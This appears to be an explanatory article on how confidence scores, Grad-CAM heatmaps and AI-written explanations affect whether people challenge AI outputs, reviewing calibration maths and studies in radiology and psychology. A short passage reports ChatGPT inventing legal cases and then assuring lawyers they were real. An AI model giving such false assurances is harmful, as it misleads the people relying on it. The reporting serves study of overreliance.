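# Do confidence scores and saliency heatmaps make AI outputs harder to challenge?

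## Confidence scores, heatmaps and what it means to challenge an output

Many AI systems that classify images or records display a confidence score or a saliency heatmap with their answers. A confidence score is a number, usually a percentage, that represents the system's certainty about one answer. A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay marking the parts of the input that most influenced the answer, as estimated by some method. Developers add these displays to help users tell when to doubt the system. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have been testing whether the displays sometimes lead people to abandon their own correct observations instead.

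A radiographer, the health professional who takes X-ray images, might see a thin dark line across a wrist bone and take it for a fracture. The software might then output "no fracture, 95%", with a heatmap that is brightest elsewhere on the wrist. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, put student and qualified radiographers in a similar position, with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations.

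To challenge the output, the radiographer has to act on her doubt by recording her own reading, calling a radiologist or taking another view of the wrist. Contestability is the degree to which a person can dispute an output and get it reviewed or changed, and much of it depends on the institution. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments and devices, tells hospitals that adopt fracture-detection software to have clear local protocols for disagreements between staff and software. But these protocols only help if staff voice their disagreement. If the radiographer sees the 95% confidence score and decides she was looking at a shadow, nobody else learns that she had doubted the output.

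### Where the percentage comes from

A classifier ends its computation with one raw score for each label it can give. Raw scores have no natural unit and can be negative, so most systems pass them through a function called softmax, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out in its usual form. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total:

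$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z is the raw score and p is the resulting share. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for "no fracture" and 0 for "fracture". Then e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the total is 8.39, and the shares are 88% and 12%. The screen shows the larger share. Only the gap between the raw scores matters, so 12 and 10 would also give 88% and 12%. A gap of 3 gives the 95% on the radiographer's screen. The shares always add up to 100% across the labels the developer chose, even for a picture that fits none of them.

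Nothing in this arithmetic compares the percentage with results. That comparison is the business of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often outputs with that confidence are right. Of 200 outputs marked 90%, 180 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the ideal as

$$P(\text{output is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

and estimate the shortfall by sorting outputs into bands of similar confidence. In each band they take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy, and then they average the differences, giving fuller bands more weight. The result is the expected calibration error. If 150 of the 200 outputs marked 90% are right, that band is off by 15 points. If another 100 outputs marked 60% include exactly 60 right ones, the second band is off by nothing, and the expected calibration error over all 300 is 10 points.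 How close real systems come to the ideal is a matter for measurement.

Even a perfectly calibrated score of 90% doesn't give the radiographer the software's chance of being right when she disagrees with it. Calibration describes all the outputs marked 90%, and the ones she disputes are a skewed sample. Suppose there are 200 such outputs, 180 right and 20 wrong, and she reads 85% of wrists correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the software's. She will disagree with 27 of the right outputs and 17 of the wrong ones, so the software is right in 27 of 44 disputes, or 61%. If she reads 90% correctly, it is right in 18 of 36 disputes. The figure rises somewhat if she and the software tend to misread the same hard images. For example, if she reads 85% correctly but spots only 10 of the software's 20 errors, the software is right in 20 of 30 disputes.

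### How Grad-CAM colours an image

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), is one of many methods for producing heatmaps and recurs in medical imaging. It works on convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over an image to detect patterns. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM usually uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are fairly abstract but each grid position still corresponds to a place in the image.

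The method starts from the raw score of one label, before softmax. For every cell of every feature map it computes a gradient: how much the raw score would change if the number in that cell went up slightly. Averaging the gradients over a map gives that map a single weight, positive if the pattern favours the label and negative if it counts against it. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero. In symbols, with A for the feature maps, y for the label's raw score and Z for the number of cells,

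$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Software then stretches this small grid to the size of the image, usually rescales its values so that the highest gets the strongest colour, and lays the grid over the image.

A toy example with two four-cell feature maps illustrates the last steps. The first map has a 4 at top left and a 1 at bottom left, with a weight of 0.5. The second has a 3 at top right and a 1 at bottom left, with a weight of −1. All other cells are 0. Multiplying each map by its weight and adding the results gives 2 at top left, −3 at top right, −0.5 at bottom left and 0 at bottom right. The negative values are then set to zero, so only the top left has any colour. The top right, which held the strongest evidence against the label, now looks the same as the bottom right, which had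 no bearing on it.

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values to locate the object that the label names, and localisation got worse without this step. In a dispute about a fracture, though, dropping these values can hide evidence against the label. If the software has a separate raw score for "no fracture" and the heatmap explains that label, the heatmap may be blank over the dark line because the network didn't detect the line, or because the network treated it as evidence of a fracture but other regions outweighed it. The radiographer would want to know which, but the heatmap looks the same in both cases.

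In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covered a fourteenth of the image's width and height, far more than a hairline fracture does. The coloured patch has smooth edges because the grid is stretched to fit the image. Where the software rescales each map to its own maximum, the heatmap for an output at 55% confidence can be as vivid as the heatmap for one at 99%.

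Boxes drawn around regions of an image can resemble heatmaps, but they are often produced differently. NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (2024) describes BoneView, a product that draws boxes around any abnormalities it detects. Each box is part of the output and shows the location of a suspected finding, so the radiographer can look there and disagree. An output of "no fracture" comes with no box to inspect. Boxes can also be made from heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels above 15% of a map's highest value and drew a box around the largest connected patch. A user cannot tell from the box alone whether it marks a finding or a region that influenced the output.

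For numerical data, such as blood pressure and age, the usual display is a chart of feature contributions, with bars showing how much each variable raised or lowered the output. Like heatmaps and the boxes drawn from them, these charts are local explanations, meaning they explain a single output. Because the chart lists the variables, a knowledgeable user has something specific to object to. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), several users of a prescribing tool said the variables in its explanation did not seem physiologically plausible.

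### Counting who gives way

Researchers need to count behaviour to find out how these displays affect people. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. A conflict case is one in which the user's first judgement differs from the AI's output, and the switch rate is the share of conflict cases in which the user switches to the AI's answer. To count switches, an experiment must record the user's first answer before showing the AI's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) covers 22 studies, 20 of which included that step. Thirteen of the studies measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. The review's "switch fraction" is broader than the switch rate used here because it counts how often users change an initial decision after seeing advice, whether or not the advice conflicted with that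 decision.

An invented example shows why one number is never enough. Users' first answers differ from the AI's in 100 yes/no cases. The AI is right in 60 of them, so the users are right in the other 40. One group of users sees only the AI's output, and another also sees a confidence score.

| | Without a score | With a score |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (of 60) | 30 | 45 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (of 40) | 20 | 30 |
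| Switch rate | 50% | 75% |
| Wrong outputs resisted | 20 | 10 |
| Final answers right | 50 | 55 |

A developer who measured only accuracy would report that the score helped, since right answers rose from 50 to 55. But users also resisted half as many wrong outputs. They switch to the AI's answer in half the cases without the score and in three quarters with it, at the same rate whether the AI is right or wrong. The score has made them more compliant but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and accuracy rises only because the AI is right in most of these disputes. If the AI were right in 40 and wrong in 60, the same behaviour would lower accuracy from 50 to 45. A score that helped users tell the difference might produce 45 switches to right outputs and 10 to wrong ones, for 75 right answers.

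Raees and Papangelis describe two separate measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. In the example, it rises from 50% to 75%. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong, and it falls from 50% to 25%. The second measure matters more for contestability, because a hospital that relies on its staff to notice the software's mistakes would hear of half as many.

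Real readings also show a net gain that includes some losses. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025), inexperienced residents read children's X-rays alone and then with AI. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. The net gain of 2.6 points is a real benefit to patients, but more than a quarter of the changes were for the worse. These percentages are not enough to calculate a switch rate, which also requires the number of cases in which the residents disagreed with the AI and kept their own diagnosis.

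Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than counting any of this, but it measures something else. Raees and Papangelis point out that a user can give high ratings to software that mostly agrees with them without ever having distinguished a good output from a bad one. People can also rate advice lower without relying on it less. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, all of it prepared by human experts, and told some of them that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed an AI had produced it, but their diagnoses followed it just as much.

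### Deference to the bare answer

People sometimes follow a machine's advice despite contrary information, a tendency known as automation bias. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. One of the best-known demonstrations in medical imaging is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

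| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists in this experiment deferred to suggestions when a heatmap was available, so the result doesn't prove that they would defer to a suggestion alone, or show how much the heatmap contributed. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), from the society that publishes the journal, includes pictures of the screen with results "via a heatmap" and with the heatmap switched off. It mentions no confidence score, and presents showing the probability of each output as a possible safeguard.

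The size of the effect is also uncertain. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading unaided, Diagnostic Imaging reported in *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Radiologists might have misread some of the 12 mammograms without AI. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The direction of the result is still believable, and later work with an unaided comparison partly supports it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" dropped from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Very experienced readers stayed at 19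 of 30, unlike the veterans in the mammography experiment, but with so few readers neither study settles how much experience protects against the effect.

Those false alarms are the opposite of the radiographer's problem, in which the software finds nothing. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers that is closer to the radiographer's problem. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI.

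The experiment by Gaube and colleagues is better evidence on whether doctors defer to advice shown without a heatmap or confidence score. The advice consisted of written findings and a primary diagnosis. Each of the 265 physicians saw eight cases, two of them with wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis in both of those cases and another 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. Among internists and emergency physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% rejected it both times. Calling the source a human made no significant difference to accuracy. Physicians saw the advice together with the X-ray and recorded no diagnosis beforehand, so these figures describe overreliance but not how often the advice changed a physician's answer. They do show that written advice alone can be enough to lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

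A study of confidence scores or heatmaps therefore has to show how much the display adds to the deference people already give AI outputs. It needs to give people the same outputs with and without the display, and some of those outputs must be wrong. Many otherwise careful studies meet only one of these requirements. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) varied whether advice came with a visual annotation, but all the advice was correct, so it could not detect overreliance. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors saw wrong advice, but the numerical risk came with a written interpretation, so we can't tell which of the two swayed them.

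*AI can mislead radiologists* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026) describes a mammography experiment, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, that bears more directly on the question. Six radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI recommendations, then with the recommendations plus Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. The investigators had altered 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 with them. The heatmap round came last, so practice may explain part of the drop, and the study had only six readers. Still, the radiologists deferred less to wrong advice when the same recommendations came with heatmaps.

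## Why a number or a picture may carry authority, and tests with displays that say nothing

Pesapane's result runs counter to the worry that displays make people defer more. That worry comes largely from history and social psychology. On that view, a percentage or a heatmap can work as an authority cue, meaning that it makes people defer for reasons other than the information it carries. The rival view is that people who defer to a confidence score are making sensible use of good evidence. On both views, many users would switch to the AI's answer when it comes with a high score. But if a display carries no usable information, people should still defer to it on the first view and ignore it on the second.

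### Numbers, machine-made images and confident advisers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that public officials rely so heavily on quantification because it protects people whose judgement others don't trust. An official who decides by personal expertise can be accused of bias, while one who follows a calculation can present the decision as the result of a rule. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed its cost-benefit analyses of dams and waterways while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects.

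By Porter's argument, a percentage looks impersonal, and a radiographer who overrules it can cite only her own reading of the image. The Corps' opponents could go through its figures and dispute them, which is partly why its methods became so elaborate. The radiographer can't do the same with a confidence score of 95%, because it comes without the working behind it.

The usual reference on the authority of pictures is *Objectivity* (2007), by the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. They describe a nineteenth-century ideal, which they call mechanical objectivity, that led makers of scientific atlases to try to keep their own interpretation out of their images. Many came to prefer photographs to drawings, even where a drawing would have been clearer. A heatmap resembles such a photograph because software generates it and nobody draws it. The resemblance is partly misleading, since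 developers decide, for example, whether to drop the evidence against a label and whether to stretch a faint map to full colour. Daston and Galison also describe how twentieth-century atlas makers, including those who worked with X-rays, came to rely openly on trained judgement, because an image free of interpretation was of little use to someone who hadn't learned to read it.

Neither book measured how anyone reacts to a display. Psychologists have come closer with experiments on human advisers. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to compare two imaginary financial analysts who gave probabilities that stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the analyst who gave more extreme probabilities, even though that analyst was overconfident. In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found that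 people took a precise estimate as a sign of confidence and preferred advisers who gave one. If this carries over to software, people should find a score of 94.7% more persuasive than one of 95%, though the extra digit is of almost no use to them.

People correct for misplaced confidence when they find out about it. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had participants judge witnesses who differed in confidence. Participants found the more confident witness more believable until they learned that both had made a mistake, and then they favoured the witness who had been less sure of the mistaken detail. Many AI users can't make this correction because nobody tells them afterwards which outputs were wrong.

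Shivani Kapania and colleagues applied the idea of authority to AI in *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"* (2022), using 32 interviews and 459 survey responses from India. They define "AI authority" as a legitimised power to influence what people do without adequate evidence of what the system can do. Some participants forgave an AI system's failures or blamed themselves for them. These were attitudes to AI in general, in a country where Kapania and colleagues argue that many people see it as something to aspire to. They didn't compare the same output with and without a score, so the study doesn't show that a percentage adds to the authority AI already has.

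### When deferring to a score is reasonable

Suppose a user has to choose between two answers, A and B, which were equally likely before anyone looked at the case. She examines it and is 70% sure of A. The AI outputs B with a confidence score of 90%. Assume that both figures are calibrated and that the evidence is independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Her evidence then favours A by 70 to 30, the AI's favours B by 90 to 10, and multiplying the odds combines them:

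$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.26$$

Odds of 0.26 to 1 give A a chance of about 21%. She should switch, and if she does, we don't need authority to explain why.

If outputs marked 90% are right only 60% of the time, the second fraction becomes 0.4/0.6, the odds rise to about 1.56, and A has a chance of about 61%. She should keep her answer, though the screen looks the same.

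| How often outputs marked 90% are right | Chance that A is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | B |
| 75% | 44% | B |
| 70% | 50% | Either |
| 60% | 61% | A |
| 50% | 70% | A |

In this simple setting, she should side with whichever of the two is more often right at that level of certainty. If she had been 95% sure of A, she should have kept it even against a calibrated 90% from the AI, since A would still have had a 68% chance of being right. This calculation depends on the two assumptions. If A had been the likelier answer from the start, both figures would already reflect that, and multiplying them would count it twice. Multiplying them would also be wrong if she and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

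A user rarely knows which row of the table applies to her. If she thinks it equally likely that such outputs are right 90% or 60% of the time, she should give this one a 75% chance of being right, which is still enough to justify switching to the AI's answer. She may then give up a correct answer for a wrong one even though her reasoning is sound. So overreliance by itself is weak evidence of an authority cue. An inflated score will mislead a careful person too, and the remedy then is a more accurate score.

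Displays with no usable information make a cleaner test, though the rational account can partly explain deference even to these. A user might reasonably guess that developers who bothered to add an explanation also built a better system. If she defers for that reason, she has misjudged the developers but still treated the display as evidence.

### Numbers without labels

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) tested how people react to numbers they have almost no way to interpret. The participants were 96 students on an AI course at an American university and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. They imagined being stranded on another planet, dependent on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They then watched videos of three robots that differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in ordinary language, for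 example that it needed to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its moves, as in "I will stand still". The third displayed rows of unlabelled figures such as 1.32998974.

The figures were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much future reward each available action would bring. They show which action the robot rates highest but not why. Nobody told the participants what the figures were or which row belonged to which action. A small minority of the students worked out that the robot was choosing the action with the highest number, so the display gave them some information.

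Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities. The students found the announcing robot easier to understand than the numerical one, but ranked the numerical one as more intelligent. The people without an AI background preferred the announcing robot to the numerical one on four of the five qualities and had no clear preference on intelligence.

The written comments suggest that the two groups respected the numbers for different reasons. Students took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, and many thought they could use them to debug it later, even if they couldn't make sense of them yet. Some of the others found the obscurity itself impressive. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

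Ehsan and Riedl (2021) use this result in a companion paper, *Explainability Pitfalls*, as their main example of an explanation that does harm although nobody meant it to deceive. They write that the unlabelled numbers increased trust, but the rankings support a narrower claim. The students thought the numerical robot more intelligent than the announcing robot, which gave no explanation. Overall, the numerical robot came last, well behind the robot that gave reasons. Of the five questions, the closest to trust asked about confidence in each robot's ability to do its task. On that question, the people without an AI background ranked the numerical robot below the announcing one, and the students ranked the two about equally.

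The participants also couldn't accept or reject a move. They only watched recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone impressed by the figures would have let a wrong move through.

Lai and Tan (2019) varied a number that is closer to a confidence score in an experiment on detecting deception. According to the summary in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), stating the AI's accuracy raised people's trust even when the stated accuracy was only 50%. With two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing, as the last row of the table above shows, so people who believed the figure should have ignored the AI. This is better evidence for an authority cue than the robot rankings, because a figure that gave people no reason to trust the AI appears to have raised their trust. However, the AI was better at the task than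 the participants were, so following it more often would have improved their answers, and the extra trust didn't amount to extra harm.

### Reasons without content

In an early study of empty explanations, Ellen Langer and colleagues (1978) had a researcher approach 120 people at a library's copying machine and ask to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% if told "because I have to make copies", which adds no information. With 20 pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than no reason. People seem to have accepted it only when little was at stake.

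In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in a nutrition app and deliberately kept the stakes low. Thirty people planned a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad and preferred to avoid it if that didn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebo explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real explanations, which described how the app used calories and nutritional values and stated how certain it was about its recommendation.

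| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people in the placebo group felt they had understood the processing, although they had learned nothing about it. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn of this illusion of understanding in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. They argue that a convincing but poor explanation can lead a doctor to follow flawed advice simply because nothing in it conflicts with what the doctor already believes. This mechanism is plausible and more specific than general awe of machines, but they don't measure it.

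The salad choices are weaker evidence of a link between trust and behaviour than they seem. The placebo text promised that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The no-explanation group saw the salad marked as recommended, but without that promise. The four people in the placebo group who chose the salad wanted the best result for the mother, and three who refused it were aware that the app promised a better result. All seven were responding to a claim about the outcome. The claim was unsupported, but it wasn't empty in the way that "because I have to make copies" is. The salad also wasn't a mistake, since the mother would have accepted it for a good enough result, so the experiment can't show greater acceptance of errors.

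The groups were also very small, so Eiband and colleagues reported the results without statistical tests. Suppose the placebo made no difference and four of the 20 people without real explanations were going to choose salad anyway. By chance, all four would be in the placebo group about 4% of the time, and all four would be in the same group, whichever it was, about 9% of the time.

Of the ten people given real explanations, four chose the salad and cited the system's high certainty. Five refused it despite that certainty, because the gain over the alternatives seemed too small to override the mother's tastes. These five treated the figure roughly as a sensible person would, since high certainty that one meal is better doesn't mean it is much better.

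Spillner and colleagues later tested plausible explanations with no faithfulness, meaning that they did not reflect what the model computed. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw the verdicts of a supposed AI that was right half the time. For half of the participants, each verdict came with a paragraph that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Some paragraphs praised the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no access to, but no participant remarked on this.

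The switch rate was 8% in both groups. When the first answer was correct, people gave it up in 9% of conflict cases without explanations and 7% with them. But the group with explanations rated their trust in the AI somewhat higher, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people filled in that questionnaire, and the study found no statistically significant differences in switching or in people's views of the AI. A large rise in switching from the explanations would probably have been visible, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

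*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) reports a contrasting result from an online experiment in which 162 people used an unreliable system on a task that was hard for them to assess. People who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system more than people who saw only its predictions. The extra trust also carried over into their behaviour, as they more often changed their own initial predictions to match the system's. The difference between the two tasks may explain the contrasting results. Most people have an opinion about a Eurovision song after 20 seconds of listening, but someone who can't judge the answer has little except the explanation to go on. This is still a guess, because no single experiment of this kind has yet varied how easily people can judge the answer. If it is right, a radiographer with years of practice should be less susceptible to misleading explanations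 than a trainee.

FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* reports that, in a 2024 experiment at Aalto University, people did better at a letter-recognition task when they believed an AI was assisting them, even if they had heard that it was unreliable and although there was no AI. This placebo effect came from the supposed assistant as a whole and not from any display, which is another reason to compare the same AI with and without the display. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with placebo ones as well as with none. Without the placebo group, researchers can't tell how much of an effect comes from the explanation's content.

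### Explanations written by language models

Language models now produce explanations on request that may be as detached from the computation as the Eurovision paragraphs were. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model asked to explain an answer generates more text, with no record of how it produced the answer. Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real. For the wider claim that people trust meaningless explanations, Sarkar cites the photocopier and nutrition-app studies, so the claim has the same weaknesses as those studies.

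In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated both their understanding and their trust higher when a conventional visual explanation came with one written by a language model than when they saw the visual alone. Better understanding may have justified the extra trust, or the text may have produced only a feeling of understanding, like the one in the nutrition app. Ratings can't distinguish between these possibilities or show whether people would have accepted more wrong outputs.

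*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the acceptance of errors and included a placebo. Its title describes AI-written explanations as "trust heuristics", or mental shortcuts to trust. However, no people took part. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which stood in for non-expert readers. Both models date from before mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

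The judges assessed forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In the placebo test, they estimated the size of a forecast's error. They always saw the data, each variable's contribution and the forecasting model's past performance. In some cases they also saw a written explanation of the forecast, and in others an explanation written for a different week.

| | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
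|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of text detectably changed accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, whatever its content, raised the judges' confidence. The data are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. Confidence rose by less than a tenth of a point with the wrong week's text, and the rise just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study also found no difference between the real and placebo texts, but this does not show that they work equally well.

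A separate test by the same group produced a much larger effect. The researchers tampered with the input data to make the forecasts unreliable, had language models write explanations of those forecasts, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a written explanation, but only 15% with one. They also accepted 98% of the good forecasts with an explanation, compared with 95% without. The explanations seem to have made the judges more likely to call any forecast reliable, which slightly improved their judgments of good forecasts but made them miss many more bad ones.

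If people behaved this way, the explanations would clearly be making errors harder to challenge. The effect might not come from an authority cue, though, because the explanations accurately described how the tampered figures had led to the forecast, and that content could have misled a reader. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect may be larger in people, who they say are more easily swayed by fluent writing, but they acknowledge that only an experiment with people can settle this.

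### Brain scans as decoration

The best-known evidence that pictures carry authority comes from a study of brain images rather than AI. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2008), David McCabe and Alan Castel gave students short articles on brain research, some of them fictional and badly argued. One article's argument was that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics activate the same part of the brain. Students rated the scientific reasoning more highly when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. The brain image added nothing to the argument, so the result closely fitted the authority-cue account, and writers on persuasive images have often cited it.

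In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), Robert Michael and colleagues set out to build on the finding that brain images make articles more convincing, but couldn't reproduce it. They then ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, pooled their data with the original results, and concluded that a brain image had little or no influence on how convincing people found an article. Later work suggests that irrelevant words may be the stronger cue. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant statements about the brain made explanations more convincing, and that adding a brain image to them had no further effect.

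These results remove one of the main reasons to assume that any scientific-looking picture makes a claim more believable. They don't show whether heatmaps have this effect, because the brain images only accompanied a text, whereas a heatmap covers the evidence the user is judging and draws attention to parts of it. A heatmap might mislead a radiographer by drawing her attention to the wrong part of the wrist, even if she isn't impressed by it. Readers of the brain articles also had no earlier answer of their own to give up, so even the original effect was about how plausible they found someone else's argument.

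### Trust, reading and checking

Higher trust matters more if it leads people to check outputs less carefully. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its recommendations, and they used its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. One participant with little trust in the system "had to check what it claimed". The associations were fairly weak, with trust accounting for about 7% of the variation in how often people used the explanations and 8% for the evidence. They are also only correlations, so trust may have discouraged people from checking, or people who checked may have found reasons to trust the system less.

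People may also not read explanations at all. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. The investigators planted an instruction in one of the explanations to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who were shown it missed it. People spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 45% of all cases.

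People can't be persuaded by content they haven't read, so these figures seem to favour the authority-cue account. But people who skip an explanation may also be ignoring the whole display and relying only on the AI's answer. The hidden instruction was also in an unusual place. It came with the easiest case in the set, where the AI agreed with the answer every participant had already given, so they had little reason to read on. People took about four times as long over their final decision with a written explanation as with none, and about 1.8 times as long when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed. So people do look harder when the AI disagrees with them, but nobody hid an instruction in one of those cases to test how much they took in.

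## How well scores and heatmaps reveal a model's errors

How far a user should defer to a display depends on how well it separates the model's right outputs from its wrong ones. Researchers can measure this without users by comparing scores or heatmaps with the correct answers. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that is right 80% of the time and displays 80% on every output is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help anyone decide which outputs to dispute. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right output scores higher than every wrong one.

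### Why neural networks tend to be overconfident

Training usually reduces a penalty, which for each image is minus the natural logarithm of the share the network gives the correct label. With raw scores of 2 for the correct label and 0 for the other, the correct label gets 88% and the penalty is 0.13. Widening the gap to 3 cuts the penalty to 0.05, and a gap of 5 cuts it to 0.007. So even after a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the penalty by widening the gaps. The network then produces wide gaps on new images too, including the ones it gets wrong.

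Guo and colleagues observed this in 2017 with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, their network's penalty on new images rose while its error rate was still falling, from 29% to 27%, because its estimates of its chance of being right were getting worse even as it chose labels more accurately. A network of this type with 110 layers had an expected calibration error of 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for an older five-layer design. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer image classifiers were underconfident rather than overconfident.

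Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest penalty on labelled images kept out of training. If T is 2, raw scores of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the displayed confidence drops from 88% to 73%. The 95% on the radiographer's screen would drop to 82%. The answer stays the same, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number can't change which is largest. On CIFAR-100, this single adjustment reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3.

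*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a network may need several temperatures if it is overconfident about some labels or kinds of image and not others. Developers then need more labelled images to set them. With only two labels, temperature scaling leaves the outputs in the same order, from most to least confident, so the AUROC doesn't change, and an error that had one of the highest scores before the correction still has one of the highest after it.

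### Data unlike the training data

The right temperature depends on the images used to choose it. Guo and colleagues assumed that later images would come from the same source, but a hospital that buys software often can't assume this.

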